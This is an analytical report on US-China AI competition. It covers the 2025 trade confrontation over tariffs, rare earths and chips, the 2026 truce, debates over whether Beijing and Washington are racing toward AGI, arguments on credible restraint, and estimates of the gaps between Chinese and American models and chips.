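The rare-earth figures come from the International Energy Agency, as cited in Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The gallium figure comes from The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The think tank MacroPolo counted the researchers. The download figures come from a study by MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

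A supplier's leverage depends more on how quickly buyers could replace the supply than on its market share. A new rare-earth mine can take a decade to develop, and no other company has come close to copying ASML's best machines. But a company that builds on a Chinese open-weight model already has a copy that Beijing can't take back, and it could switch to another model within weeks. These models therefore give China influence but little leverage. Washington may be the one to cut this tie. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the administration is considering a rule to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

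The two countries' shared dependence on Taiwan's chip factories is a different kind of tie, since both would lose if the factories stopped. Some Taiwanese call the factories a "silicon shield" for that reason. But the protection weakens as the United States, with TSMC's help, builds advanced factories in Arizona. The chip controls weaken it further, because China has less to lose from the destruction of factories that are not allowed to make advanced AI chips for it.

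The Dutch company ASML also depends on China, where it earned about 36 percent of its revenue in 2024 from older machines that the controls still allowed. This gives the company a reason to oppose tighter rules, and it is one of the better examples of commercial interests restraining the rivalry.

Governments can embargo goods more easily than people. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2015, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, founded in 1998, produced one of the field's most important methods, a way of training much deeper neural networks, which developers around the world still use. In AI safety, though, most American papers have no foreign co-author, so a complete break in collaboration would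 stop a small part of the work.

### The confrontation of 2025

The confrontation began in December 2024, when Joe Biden's administration tightened its chip controls and China then banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It was China's first minerals ban aimed at the United States alone.

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and by March had raised tariffs on Chinese goods by 20 percentage points. On 2 April he announced another 34 points. China matched that increase two days later and began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. These include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Within a week the new American tariffs had reached 145 percent and China's 125 percent, high enough to stop much of the trade.

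The licences did damage within weeks, faster than tariffs do. Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week in May because it had run out of magnets. That month the two governments met in Geneva and each cut tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days. American officials thought China had also agreed to release the magnets. When few arrived, the United States stopped sales of chip design software and aircraft engine parts to China, and said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students.

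In London in June, the two sides agreed to undo these steps together. China's magnet exports to the United States rose from 46 tonnes in May to 353 in June, and Washington let the software companies resume sales in early July. Later that month it made another important concession by allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, which it presented as part of the same bargain.

The calm lasted until 29 September, when the Commerce Department extended its Entity List to subsidiaries of the companies on it. China replied on 9 October with its broadest controls so far. They added five rare earths, along with battery materials and processing technology. They also covered some goods made outside China, if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This rule on foreign-made goods closely resembled the one that the United States had used against Huawei in 2020. China said it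 would review case by case any exports for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses.

The next day, Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and controls on "any and all critical software", and American share prices had their worst day in six months. Two days later he wrote that it would "all be fine". If costly threats reveal a government's resolve, Chinese officials had reason to conclude that the United States would not accept much economic harm.

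Other countries suffered as well. The Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, at the end of September. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and Honda had to cut car production in North America.

Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended its September rule for a year and cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points. China suspended the October controls for a year, promised to buy soybeans, and soon suspended the gallium ban. Each side kept the controls that gave it the most leverage, which were China's April licence requirements and the American controls on the best chips and chipmaking machines.

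### The truce in 2026

The truce has held, but both governments have kept using economic pressure. In January Washington opened the way for sales of the H200, but in June the Pentagon labelled leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the military. China responded by barring exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies, including the two best-known American rare-earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. It also excluded 46 companies from government purchasing, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026). The export ban also covered Chinese goods that companies in third countries might pass on. Beijing may have targeted the rare-earth producers to slow the search for alternatives to Chinese supply.

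The two leaders' meetings in May and September produced an extension of the truce and, Ng reports, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods. On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

A week later Washington published its rule on renting advanced chips abroad. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which the United States imposes no new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting minerals. By that standard, both countries had fallen short. China's Foreign Ministry said the rule went against what the leaders had agreed, and American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly.

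The rule could hurt China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027. China could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the gallium ban end as scheduled on 27 November, but on 24 November it extended the suspension. (Reports differ on the new end date. The Straits Times says the suspension now ends with the rest of the truce on 10 January, while Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) gives 27 January.) A Chinese airline also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

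Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told the newspaper that Beijing was being patient but had "many options". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the dispute over AI separate from the truce and "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington goes further. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. An American investigation into Chinese overproduction, due to finish by the end of the year, could lead to new tariffs before the truce runs out.

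### Restraint, coercion or a pause

Supporters of the interdependence argument can point out that the two governments came close to a full break twice in 2025 and stepped back both times. Tariffs of 145 percent lasted about a month, and the October rare-earth rule never took full effect. In November 2026 China did not retaliate when it easily could have. Companies that wanted to keep trading also had influence. Huang resigned from Nvidia early that November, and Trump lobbied for his return even as the government tightened its rules on chips.

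But the governments stepped back because each had shown it could hurt the other, so mutual coercion describes 2025 better than restraint through shared gains. Trade worth hundreds of billions of dollars did not stop Trump from imposing the tariffs in April. He reduced them after magnets began to run short and the tariffs frightened investors. A truce that rests on threats is still worth having, as nuclear deterrence is, but it gives each side a reason to escape its own dependence while keeping the other side dependent.

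China has other reasons to wait. Xi faces a party congress in 2027 and probably wants quiet relations until then. He may also be saving his strongest leverage, since using it would push buyers to find other suppliers faster. The decision of 24 November fits all of these explanations, and distinguishing between them would take a more damaging provocation. China has also been slow to give up its leverage. In November 2026 its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation, according to AsiaOne. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said that Beijing had learned to carry out its promises "step by step".

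Both countries are meanwhile trying to depend less on each other. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, so that Chinese competitors could not undercut it and drive it out of business. Global Rift reports that Bloomberg Intelligence expects production outside China of the two main magnet metals to grow 4.4-fold between 2024 and 2030 and still leave a shortfall of 36 percent. Terbium and dysprosium are scarcer still, and terbium oxide cost about $8,100 a kilogram in North America in October 2026. Japan's experience suggests that progress will be slow. After China held back rare earths in a dispute in 2010, Japan needed more than a decade to cut China's share of its supply from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

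China is doing the same with chips. Reuters reported in late 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips and wanted chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. These measures, along with China's limits on buying Nvidia's chips, suggest that Beijing is willing to accept economic costs to become independent of foreign suppliers.

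Overall goods trade between the two countries also fell by about a third between 2017 and 2025. Barbieri's measure of salience dropped from about 0.15 to 0.08, and Oneal and Russett's measure, trade with China as a share of American national income, fell from about 3 percent to less than 1.5 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the decline, because Chinese parts now reach the United States inside products from Vietnam and Mexico. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still in the United States in 2025.

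If this continues, the restraint will last about as long as it takes one side to replace what it buys from the other. The most dangerous time may come when one country has nearly done so and the other has not, since the first could then cut off supplies with little harm to itself, and the second would know it. Renewing a truce for two months at a time adds to the danger because it gives companies little reason to expect stable trade. In Copeland's theory, that expectation keeps a dependent country peaceful.

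None of this has slowed AI development much. The two governments bargained over tariffs, magnets, soybeans and chips, and neither asked the other to train smaller models or wait for safety research. China's leverage helped it get permission to buy better chips, which would speed up its developers if Beijing allowed them to buy more. Interdependence has so far limited how much each country will cut off the other, but it has left both free to build AI as quickly as they can.

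## Whether both governments seek the same goal and react to each other

Trade has left both governments free to build AI as quickly as they can, but they are not necessarily racing. The race model assumes that the two countries want the same prize, speed up in response to each other, and each act as a single player. Leading companies in both countries say they are trying to build AGI, but neither government has organized itself around that goal. The governments' clearest reactions to each other concern access to chips more than the pace of AI research.

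### What Beijing wants from AI

In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), written for a House committee, Chan says that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve existing industries and services, and that AGI is not their goal. A new $138 billion state venture capital fund fits this view, since one of its main targets is "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in September 2025, suggest that Chinese leaders have this preference because they want AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports, and because most of their influential advisers doubted that AGI was close.

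Chinese robotics is less advanced than the publicity suggests. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports that China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total. But humanoids were a tiny share of the robots China made, and most robots in Chinese factories are fixed machines that do a single task.

Chinese AI companies also lean toward physical industries. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes a RAND report comparing AI developers in the two countries. The American companies were more concentrated in software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, and the Chinese ones in robotics, self-driving, manufacturing, transport and energy. In both countries only about a fifth of the companies built foundation models, large general models that others adapt, so most AI companies in either country are not trying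 to build AGI. The Chinese pattern may owe as much to the country's huge manufacturing sector as to government policy.

### Surveys of adoption

Most surveys suggest that Chinese companies use AI widely, as would be expected if adoption policy is working. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Companies Lead World in AI Adoption Rate* covers a 2024 survey by the software company SAS. PwC's *29th Annual Global CEO Survey China Report* and a KPMG survey in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) give more recent figures.

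| Survey | Respondents | Finding | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, 2024 | 1,600 decision-makers worldwide | Company uses generative AI | 83% | 65% in the United States |
| SAS, 2024 | Same | Company has fully implemented it | 19% | 24% in the United States |
| PwC, September to November 2025 | 4,454 business leaders, 216 of them in mainland China | AI has raised revenue | 52% | 29% worldwide |
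| KPMG, third quarter of 2026 | Companies worldwide | Company has AI agents in its IT functions | 81% | 69% worldwide |

In the SAS survey, more Chinese companies had started using generative AI, but more American ones had fully implemented it. Accenture later found that 88 percent of Chinese companies that ran AI pilots in 2025 had moved beyond them, up from 46 percent a year earlier, but very few had seen a large financial gain (Zhang, *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive*, 2026). In a September 2026 survey of 205 executives in China, almost half said their returns from AI were below expectations (Yicai, *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations*, 2026). This is compatible with PwC's result, since AI can raise revenue by less than a company had hoped.

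Estimates of AI use in the United States vary widely with the survey method. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organizations, cites a government survey in which 18 percent of American companies used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. This figure is not comparable with the 83 or 81 percent in the table, because government surveys include many small businesses that consultants rarely ask. The review also cites a comparison of three American surveys that put AI use at about 18 percent of companies, 41 percent of workers and 78 percent of the labour force. These figures differ from each other by far more than China differs from anywhere else in the table.

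The surveys somewhat support the claim that Chinese companies are adopting AI quickly, but they are poor evidence of what the government wants most, because companies may adopt AI to save money whatever Beijing's priorities are.

### AGI in official texts

The strongest official evidence that Beijing wants AGI is a phrase about "exploring" paths toward it in the March 2026 five-year plan. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the State Council had used the same Chinese term once in its 2017 plan, in a list of research topics, and it appeared again in the official summary of a 2023 Politburo meeting.

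The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes the Chinese idea from AGI because it stresses goals such as higher manufacturing productivity and models tailored to particular industries. Chan agrees in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), citing a *People's Daily* article that contrasted general AI with AI built for one task. But the article also called general AI "strong AI" and said it could draw inferences as people do, which is close to the American meaning. The term is therefore still evidence that the two governments share a goal, though its ambiguity makes that evidence weaker.

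The verb "exploring" is also cautious. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, notes that "exploring pathways" implies no deadline and no confidence in any one method. The planners also want companies to develop general and industry-specific models in parallel. A government that believed AGI was two years away would probably have used more urgent language, although AI has advanced a great deal since March and Chinese leaders may have changed their minds.

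Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, argues by contrast that Beijing is combining AGI with adoption. Part of its evidence is weak, because it infers what the party-state believes from DeepSeek's R1 model and from what Alibaba's chief executive said. But the two goals can go together. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes AGI projects in Wuhan that expose AI to real-world problems to make it more general. If that method works, putting AI into factories and city services would also be AGI research, but it would be slow and would not show that Beijing was rushing to reach AGI first.

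### Chinese companies that want AGI

Several Chinese founders are much more direct about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI". Zhang Peng of Zhipu says his company exists to find out what AGI is, and Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he wanted to attempt a "moonshot" to reach it.

Alibaba's plans are the most ambitious. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and a starting point for superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally surpasses them by improving itself. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Wu had a commercial reason to make these predictions, since Alibaba sells the cloud computing that such AI would need, but American executives who make similar predictions have commercial reasons too.

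Senior Chinese officials have met founders who want AGI. Xi Jinping met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang met MiniMax's founder in early 2026. The meetings show that the government values their companies, but it could value them for exports and better factories rather than for AGI. Chan adds that Chinese executives seldom predict AGI within a few years and often expect to catch up if Americans get there first. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a method once someone has shown that it works. People who believe this have less reason to race, even if they also want AGI.

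American companies can spend far more on the goal. Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year. In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined total of about $650 billion that year, an average of more than $160 billion each, and they have since raised their plans. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. Counting Chinese state funds would narrow the gap, which reflects Chinese developers' limited capital and access to good chips more than a difference in what companies want.

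### Three signs of a race to AGI

Chan suggests three signs that would indicate a Chinese sprint toward AGI: importing as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, bringing the country's computing power under central control, and closing off its best models to protect a lead. He found none of these signs in February 2026.

The most useful sign is that Beijing limited purchases of H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers after Washington approved sales. Beijing gave up computing power that Chinese developers wanted, so it probably did not expect a decisive breakthrough within a year or two. It may still want to win a longer contest using Chinese chips.

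The other two points are weaker. Beijing could speed up AI by helping Alibaba and Tencent without taking over their data centres. Companies also have their own reasons for releasing open models, chiefly to attract users who may later pay for services. Alibaba had already kept its largest 2025 model closed.

The American government doesn't appear to be racing to AGI either. It approved the H200 sales, has left data centres in private hands, and encourages open models in its AI Action Plan. Both governments want other countries to build on their technology, so they share a goal of sorts, but that is a contest for customers and influence with no fixed end point.

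### Chinese reactions to AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, two months before the State Council released its AI plan. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a finding by Xiao (2025) that Chinese military researchers regularly treated DeepMind's capabilities as part of American state power. AlphaGo seems to have persuaded some officers that AI could outthink human commanders.

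China's AI plan also had domestic causes. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had proposed a national AI project called "China Brain" in March 2015, a year before the Lee match. Officers who wanted larger budgets could use AlphaGo to support plans they already had, and the State Council wanted AI for health care and social control as well as for defence. AlphaGo probably brought the subject to leaders' attention sooner, but China may well have made an AI plan without it. AlphaGo was also the work of a company based in London, so China was not reacting to something the American government had done.

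### Self-reliance after the chip controls

China's drive for domestic chips is the clearest case of one government reacting to the other. Chan told Congress that the first Trump administration's action against Huawei and the Biden administration's chip controls of 2022 and 2023 sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese government. In 2025 Chinese-made chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market, where Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023.

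Part of that change can be explained without policy, because companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had to buy something else. China had also wanted its own chip industry for decades. Its two largest chip manufacturers were founded in the 1990s and in 2000, and in 2014 the government set out to lead the world in chips by 2030. The state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Spending was therefore rising before the 2022 controls, although the 2019 round came after the bans on ZTE and Huawei and may have been a reaction to them.

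American export controls very likely made China's effort to produce its own chips larger and more urgent. But China was reacting to the threat of being cut off, and would have had the same reason to react if American AI research had made no progress. The effort has even slowed Chinese AI in the short run, because Beijing limited H200 imports to protect it. This case fits only loosely with the race model, in which each country speeds up because the other does.

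Chinese officials also cite American policy to justify their own. When the government promised "extraordinary measures" on chips in the 2026 plan, an article in a party journal said the United States had also used unusual means, citing the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and "Project Genesis". Trivium China reads this as encouragement for officials to be bolder. But the Genesis Mission cannot have prompted the promise, because the party leadership called for extraordinary measures in October 2025, a month before Donald Trump ordered the mission. Officials in Beijing, like those in Washington, may look for a foreign precedent after deciding what to do.

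### American reactions to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would bring forward some releases. That August OpenAI published its first open-weight language models in more than five years. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say Chinese open models prompted American companies, including OpenAI, to change their approach.

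American companies would probably have built their data centres without a Chinese rival, since they were mostly competing with one another for customers. Microsoft announced its plan to spend about $80 billion on data centres on 3 January 2025, before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, the day after the release, so they must have planned it earlier. Investors at first feared that DeepSeek's cheaper methods would reduce demand for chips.

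OpenAI also had domestic reasons to become more open. Meta had been giving away strong models since 2023, and some business customers wanted models they could run on their own computers. DeepSeek added to the pressure, but OpenAI was responding to DeepSeek as a competitor for developers, much as it might have responded to Meta.

In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, Chan writes that another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, set off a new debate in Washington and Silicon Valley in July 2026. In the same article, he describes a US-China race for "global power and influence", although he thinks Beijing is not racing to AGI. The two views are consistent if the wider rivalry does not depend on AGI.

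Some changes that look like one country reacting to the other have a common cause. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google and Meta in the United States and Baidu and Alibaba in China hurried to build similar products. All four were following OpenAI's success, and none needed a government order to do so.

### Whether each country acts as one player

Nvidia's interests have often conflicted with the American government's stated aim of staying ahead of China. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, met Trump at the White House in July 2025, days before the administration allowed sales of the H20 chip to China to resume. The timing suggests he had some influence, though the administration also wanted Chinese magnets. Later that year Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act, a Senate proposal that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to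 China. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy those chips, supported it. Congress left it out of the final defence bill in December 2025, the same month that Trump approved sales of the H200 to China.

A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would dominate the other should not have approved sales of the H200 chip to China. The decision has at least two possible explanations. Trump's officials may think the United States wins by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips, in which case they are consistently pursuing a different goal. Or the decision may be a compromise among a president who wants a trade deal, a company that wants revenue and security officials who want controls, in which case no single player chose it. The second explanation fits better with how often the policy has changed.

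Alibaba and other Chinese developers wanted to buy Nvidia's chips, but Beijing wanted them to buy domestic ones.

Chinese local governments have ambitions of their own. The city of Beijing published measures to promote *tongyong* AI in 2023, three years before a national five-year plan mentioned it. Beijing and Chongqing each have a state-run institute devoted to AGI, and Beijing's was founded by a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Part of the difference from national policy is only in the label, since Beijing's measures offer the same support for computing, data and applications as ordinary AI policies do. Local officials also want to please the central government, and may be exaggerating its wishes more than defying them.

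ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute over whether China is racing to AGI as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. Both could be right about different people. The believer has a good case that Liang and Wu are racing to AGI, and the sceptic has a better case that the officials who write five-year plans are not.

Divisions within a country matter less if its rival does not notice them. Patell and Guest give three reasons why foreign governments may treat American companies as part of the state. The Pentagon buys from the companies, and in 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government may also become more closely involved with them. And foreign officials may believe the ties are closer than they are, as Chinese military researchers apparently did with DeepMind. American officials who cite Alibaba's plans as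 evidence of Beijing's intentions may be making the same mistake. The single-player assumption therefore describes poorly how either country makes decisions, but it may describe fairly well how each sees the other.

### Whether a rival would believe in restraint

If each side exaggerates the other's unity and ambition, one of them could try to reassure the other. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this by showing restraint, which they define as not using advanced AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. A country could show this kind of restraint while developing AI as fast as possible, so their argument applies only partly to a slowdown.

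They identify two main obstacles. The "power shift problem" is that a government with good reason to keep a promise today may no longer be bound by it once AI has made it far stronger. The "type shift problem" is that a government's intentions can change, through an election or because power makes leaders more aggressive. The rival has to trust a future government in a situation nobody has faced before.

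Governments usually make promises believable by making them costly, but Patell and Guest argue that "sunk costs", which are paid whatever happens later, cannot distinguish a peaceful government from an aggressive one. In a simplified version of their argument, a government can pay S for a public gesture to prevent an attack that would cost it P. A peaceful government will pay if S is less than P. An aggressive government will also avoid the attack, and later gain G by dominating its rival, so it will pay if S is less than P + G. It will therefore copy any gesture that a peaceful government would make. If P is 10 and G is 50, the peaceful government would pay up to 10 and the aggressive one up to 60.

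A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle, because a penalty larger than G deters even an aggressive government. One such penalty is damage to a country's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a dominant country might not care what others think of it. Patell and Guest prefer material penalties, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and lose if it broke its word. The assets would have to be worth more than dominance, and such an arrangement has little precedent.

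A more ambitious approach is to make the threatening action impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove such safeguards. A rival would also have to verify that the systems it knew about were safe and that no secret ones existed. Checking for secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

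Patell and Guest are more hopeful about partial reassurance. Chinese leaders probably doubt that AI can give anyone such dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that Washington would use it to threaten China's survival. Given those doubts, regular talks, rules for AI systems and limits on military use might together lower the risk of an attack, even if none was convincing alone.

A slowdown would avoid some of these problems, because a country that does not build the dangerous system has no new power to abuse. The rival would still need to know that the slowdown was real, and it might attribute the restraint to another motive. Beijing's limits on H200 imports visibly reduced China's computing power, but an American official could reasonably see them as preparation for a longer contest. Similarly, when American executives called for slower development in September 2026, Chinese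 commentators saw an attempt to hold China back.

### Evidence that would settle these points

The best test of Beijing's goal will come when chips are less scarce. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned 500,000 AI chips. Chan's view will be much harder to defend if officials reserve most of the supply for a few laboratories training the largest possible models. If they spread it among cloud companies, factories and hospitals even though those laboratories need more chips, then adoption is their priority. The equivalent test for Washington is whether it would give up chip revenue and trade deals for several years to protect a lead in AGI.

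To measure how far the two sides react to each other, researchers would need one of them to slow down for its own reasons, such as an accident or a new law. If American developers paused for six months and Chinese spending continued as planned, domestic causes would explain most of the Chinese effort. If Chinese companies and officials eased off too, that would strongly support the race model. Dated budget drafts from before and after a rival's breakthrough would also help by showing which plans already existed.

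A good test of whether a country acts as one player is whether its government can make leading companies act against their commercial interests, for example by ordering them to stop selling chips, share computing power or delay a model. Beijing has done so by restraining purchases of Nvidia's chips. Washington's record is mixed, since it cut off Nvidia's H20 sales in April 2025 but relented three months later.

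## Whether a lead in AI lasts

Even if the United States and China both badly wanted AGI, they would have little reason to race for it if the loser caught up a few months later with no lasting disadvantage. China's best models are only months behind the American ones, but its chips are years behind.

### The gap between the best models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models by their scores on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. For each leading open-weight model, it counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the count was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

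A lag counted this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The 93-day lag on 3 December is counted from about 1 September, so it was only about seven weeks when Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers on 23 October. The lag can also change suddenly. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model scored 55 at its launch, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and two other American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, so three more points would have cut the lag to zero.

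The measured gap depends even more on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison based on 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

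In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Britain's AI Security Institute got a similar result with different models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A country can therefore be close behind on an average of many tests but further behind on a skill that matters to its armed forces.

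All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, but the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, and it did not launch a model of the same class for general use until June. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but they have less computing power to build them. The gap between released models therefore probably understates the American lead.

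### How the gap has moved since 2023

No single set of tests covers the whole period, because models soon get nearly full marks on old tests. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, therefore sets the best score of each era to 100. The table combines its scores with two averages from Epoch AI, Raschka's count, and the estimates in Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026).

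| Date | What is compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | American and Chinese AI, as some experts judged it | Three years or more |
| 2023 | Meta's open Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40 points against 76 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, released seven months earlier | 94 points against 96 |
| October 2025 | Best open and closed models | Three months on average |
| January to May 2026 | Best open and closed models | Four months on average |
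| July 2026 | New Chinese models and the best American ones | Weeks |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | About three months |

The best open models of 2023 were American, so the early rows give little information about China. Citing Epoch AI, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Donald Trump, told a House committee that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. That average includes the early period, when China was further behind.

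Since early 2025, the lag of Chinese models behind American ones has risen and fallen by a few months without a clear trend. American companies keep releasing better models, and Chinese companies keep matching them. If the pattern continues, being first with an ordinary model brings a few months of better sales, which is a small gain for a country.

A four-month lag can still be a large difference in ability. Epoch AI compares the average gap in early 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If models improve faster, the gap in ability grows even when the lag in months stays the same.

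### The gap in chips and computing power

Little is disclosed about China's largest data centres, but satellite images can show their cooling equipment. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses such images to count and measure the rooftop cooling units at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which shows roughly how much power the chips inside can use. The analysis leaves out one of the site's three zones because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. In the other two zones, three buildings seemed to be running. In one image, coloured smears around the cooling fans showed that the blades were turning.

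Cottier and Bye then worked out which chips Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, so the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with an uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, had about 14 times as much computing power as the Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, since updated, lists the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, which raises the ratio to about 18. Comparing single sites can exaggerate the gap between the countries, because China could spread its chips over more places. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates the American advantage in total AI compute at about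 nine to one. Dan Wang's estimate was seven to one.

Huawei's chips also need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the power of the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. An actual H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, counting its share of an Nvidia server. China has plenty of electricity and can probably supply the difference, but extra power does not make up for a shortage of chips.

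Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarize Epoch AI's estimates of what the two companies produce. The longer version gives these figures:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading 2026 chip, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations per second | 2 | 13.5 |

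By one estimate, Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but its chips will provide less than 4 percent as much total computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate of Huawei's computing power from the Institute for Progress, equivalent to between 155,000 and 400,000 Nvidia H100s. Huawei's total is far below Nvidia's under either estimate, although the two differ substantially.

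The main bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the American export controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but by then the weakness of Huawei's chips would matter more than the memory shortage. Epoch AI expects the chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

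These comparisons use the chips' rated computing speed. Memory speed often matters more for running trained models, and Huawei's best 2026 chip may provide as much of it per dollar as Nvidia's. For training, the real gap is probably wider than the gap in rated speed because Huawei's software is less mature.

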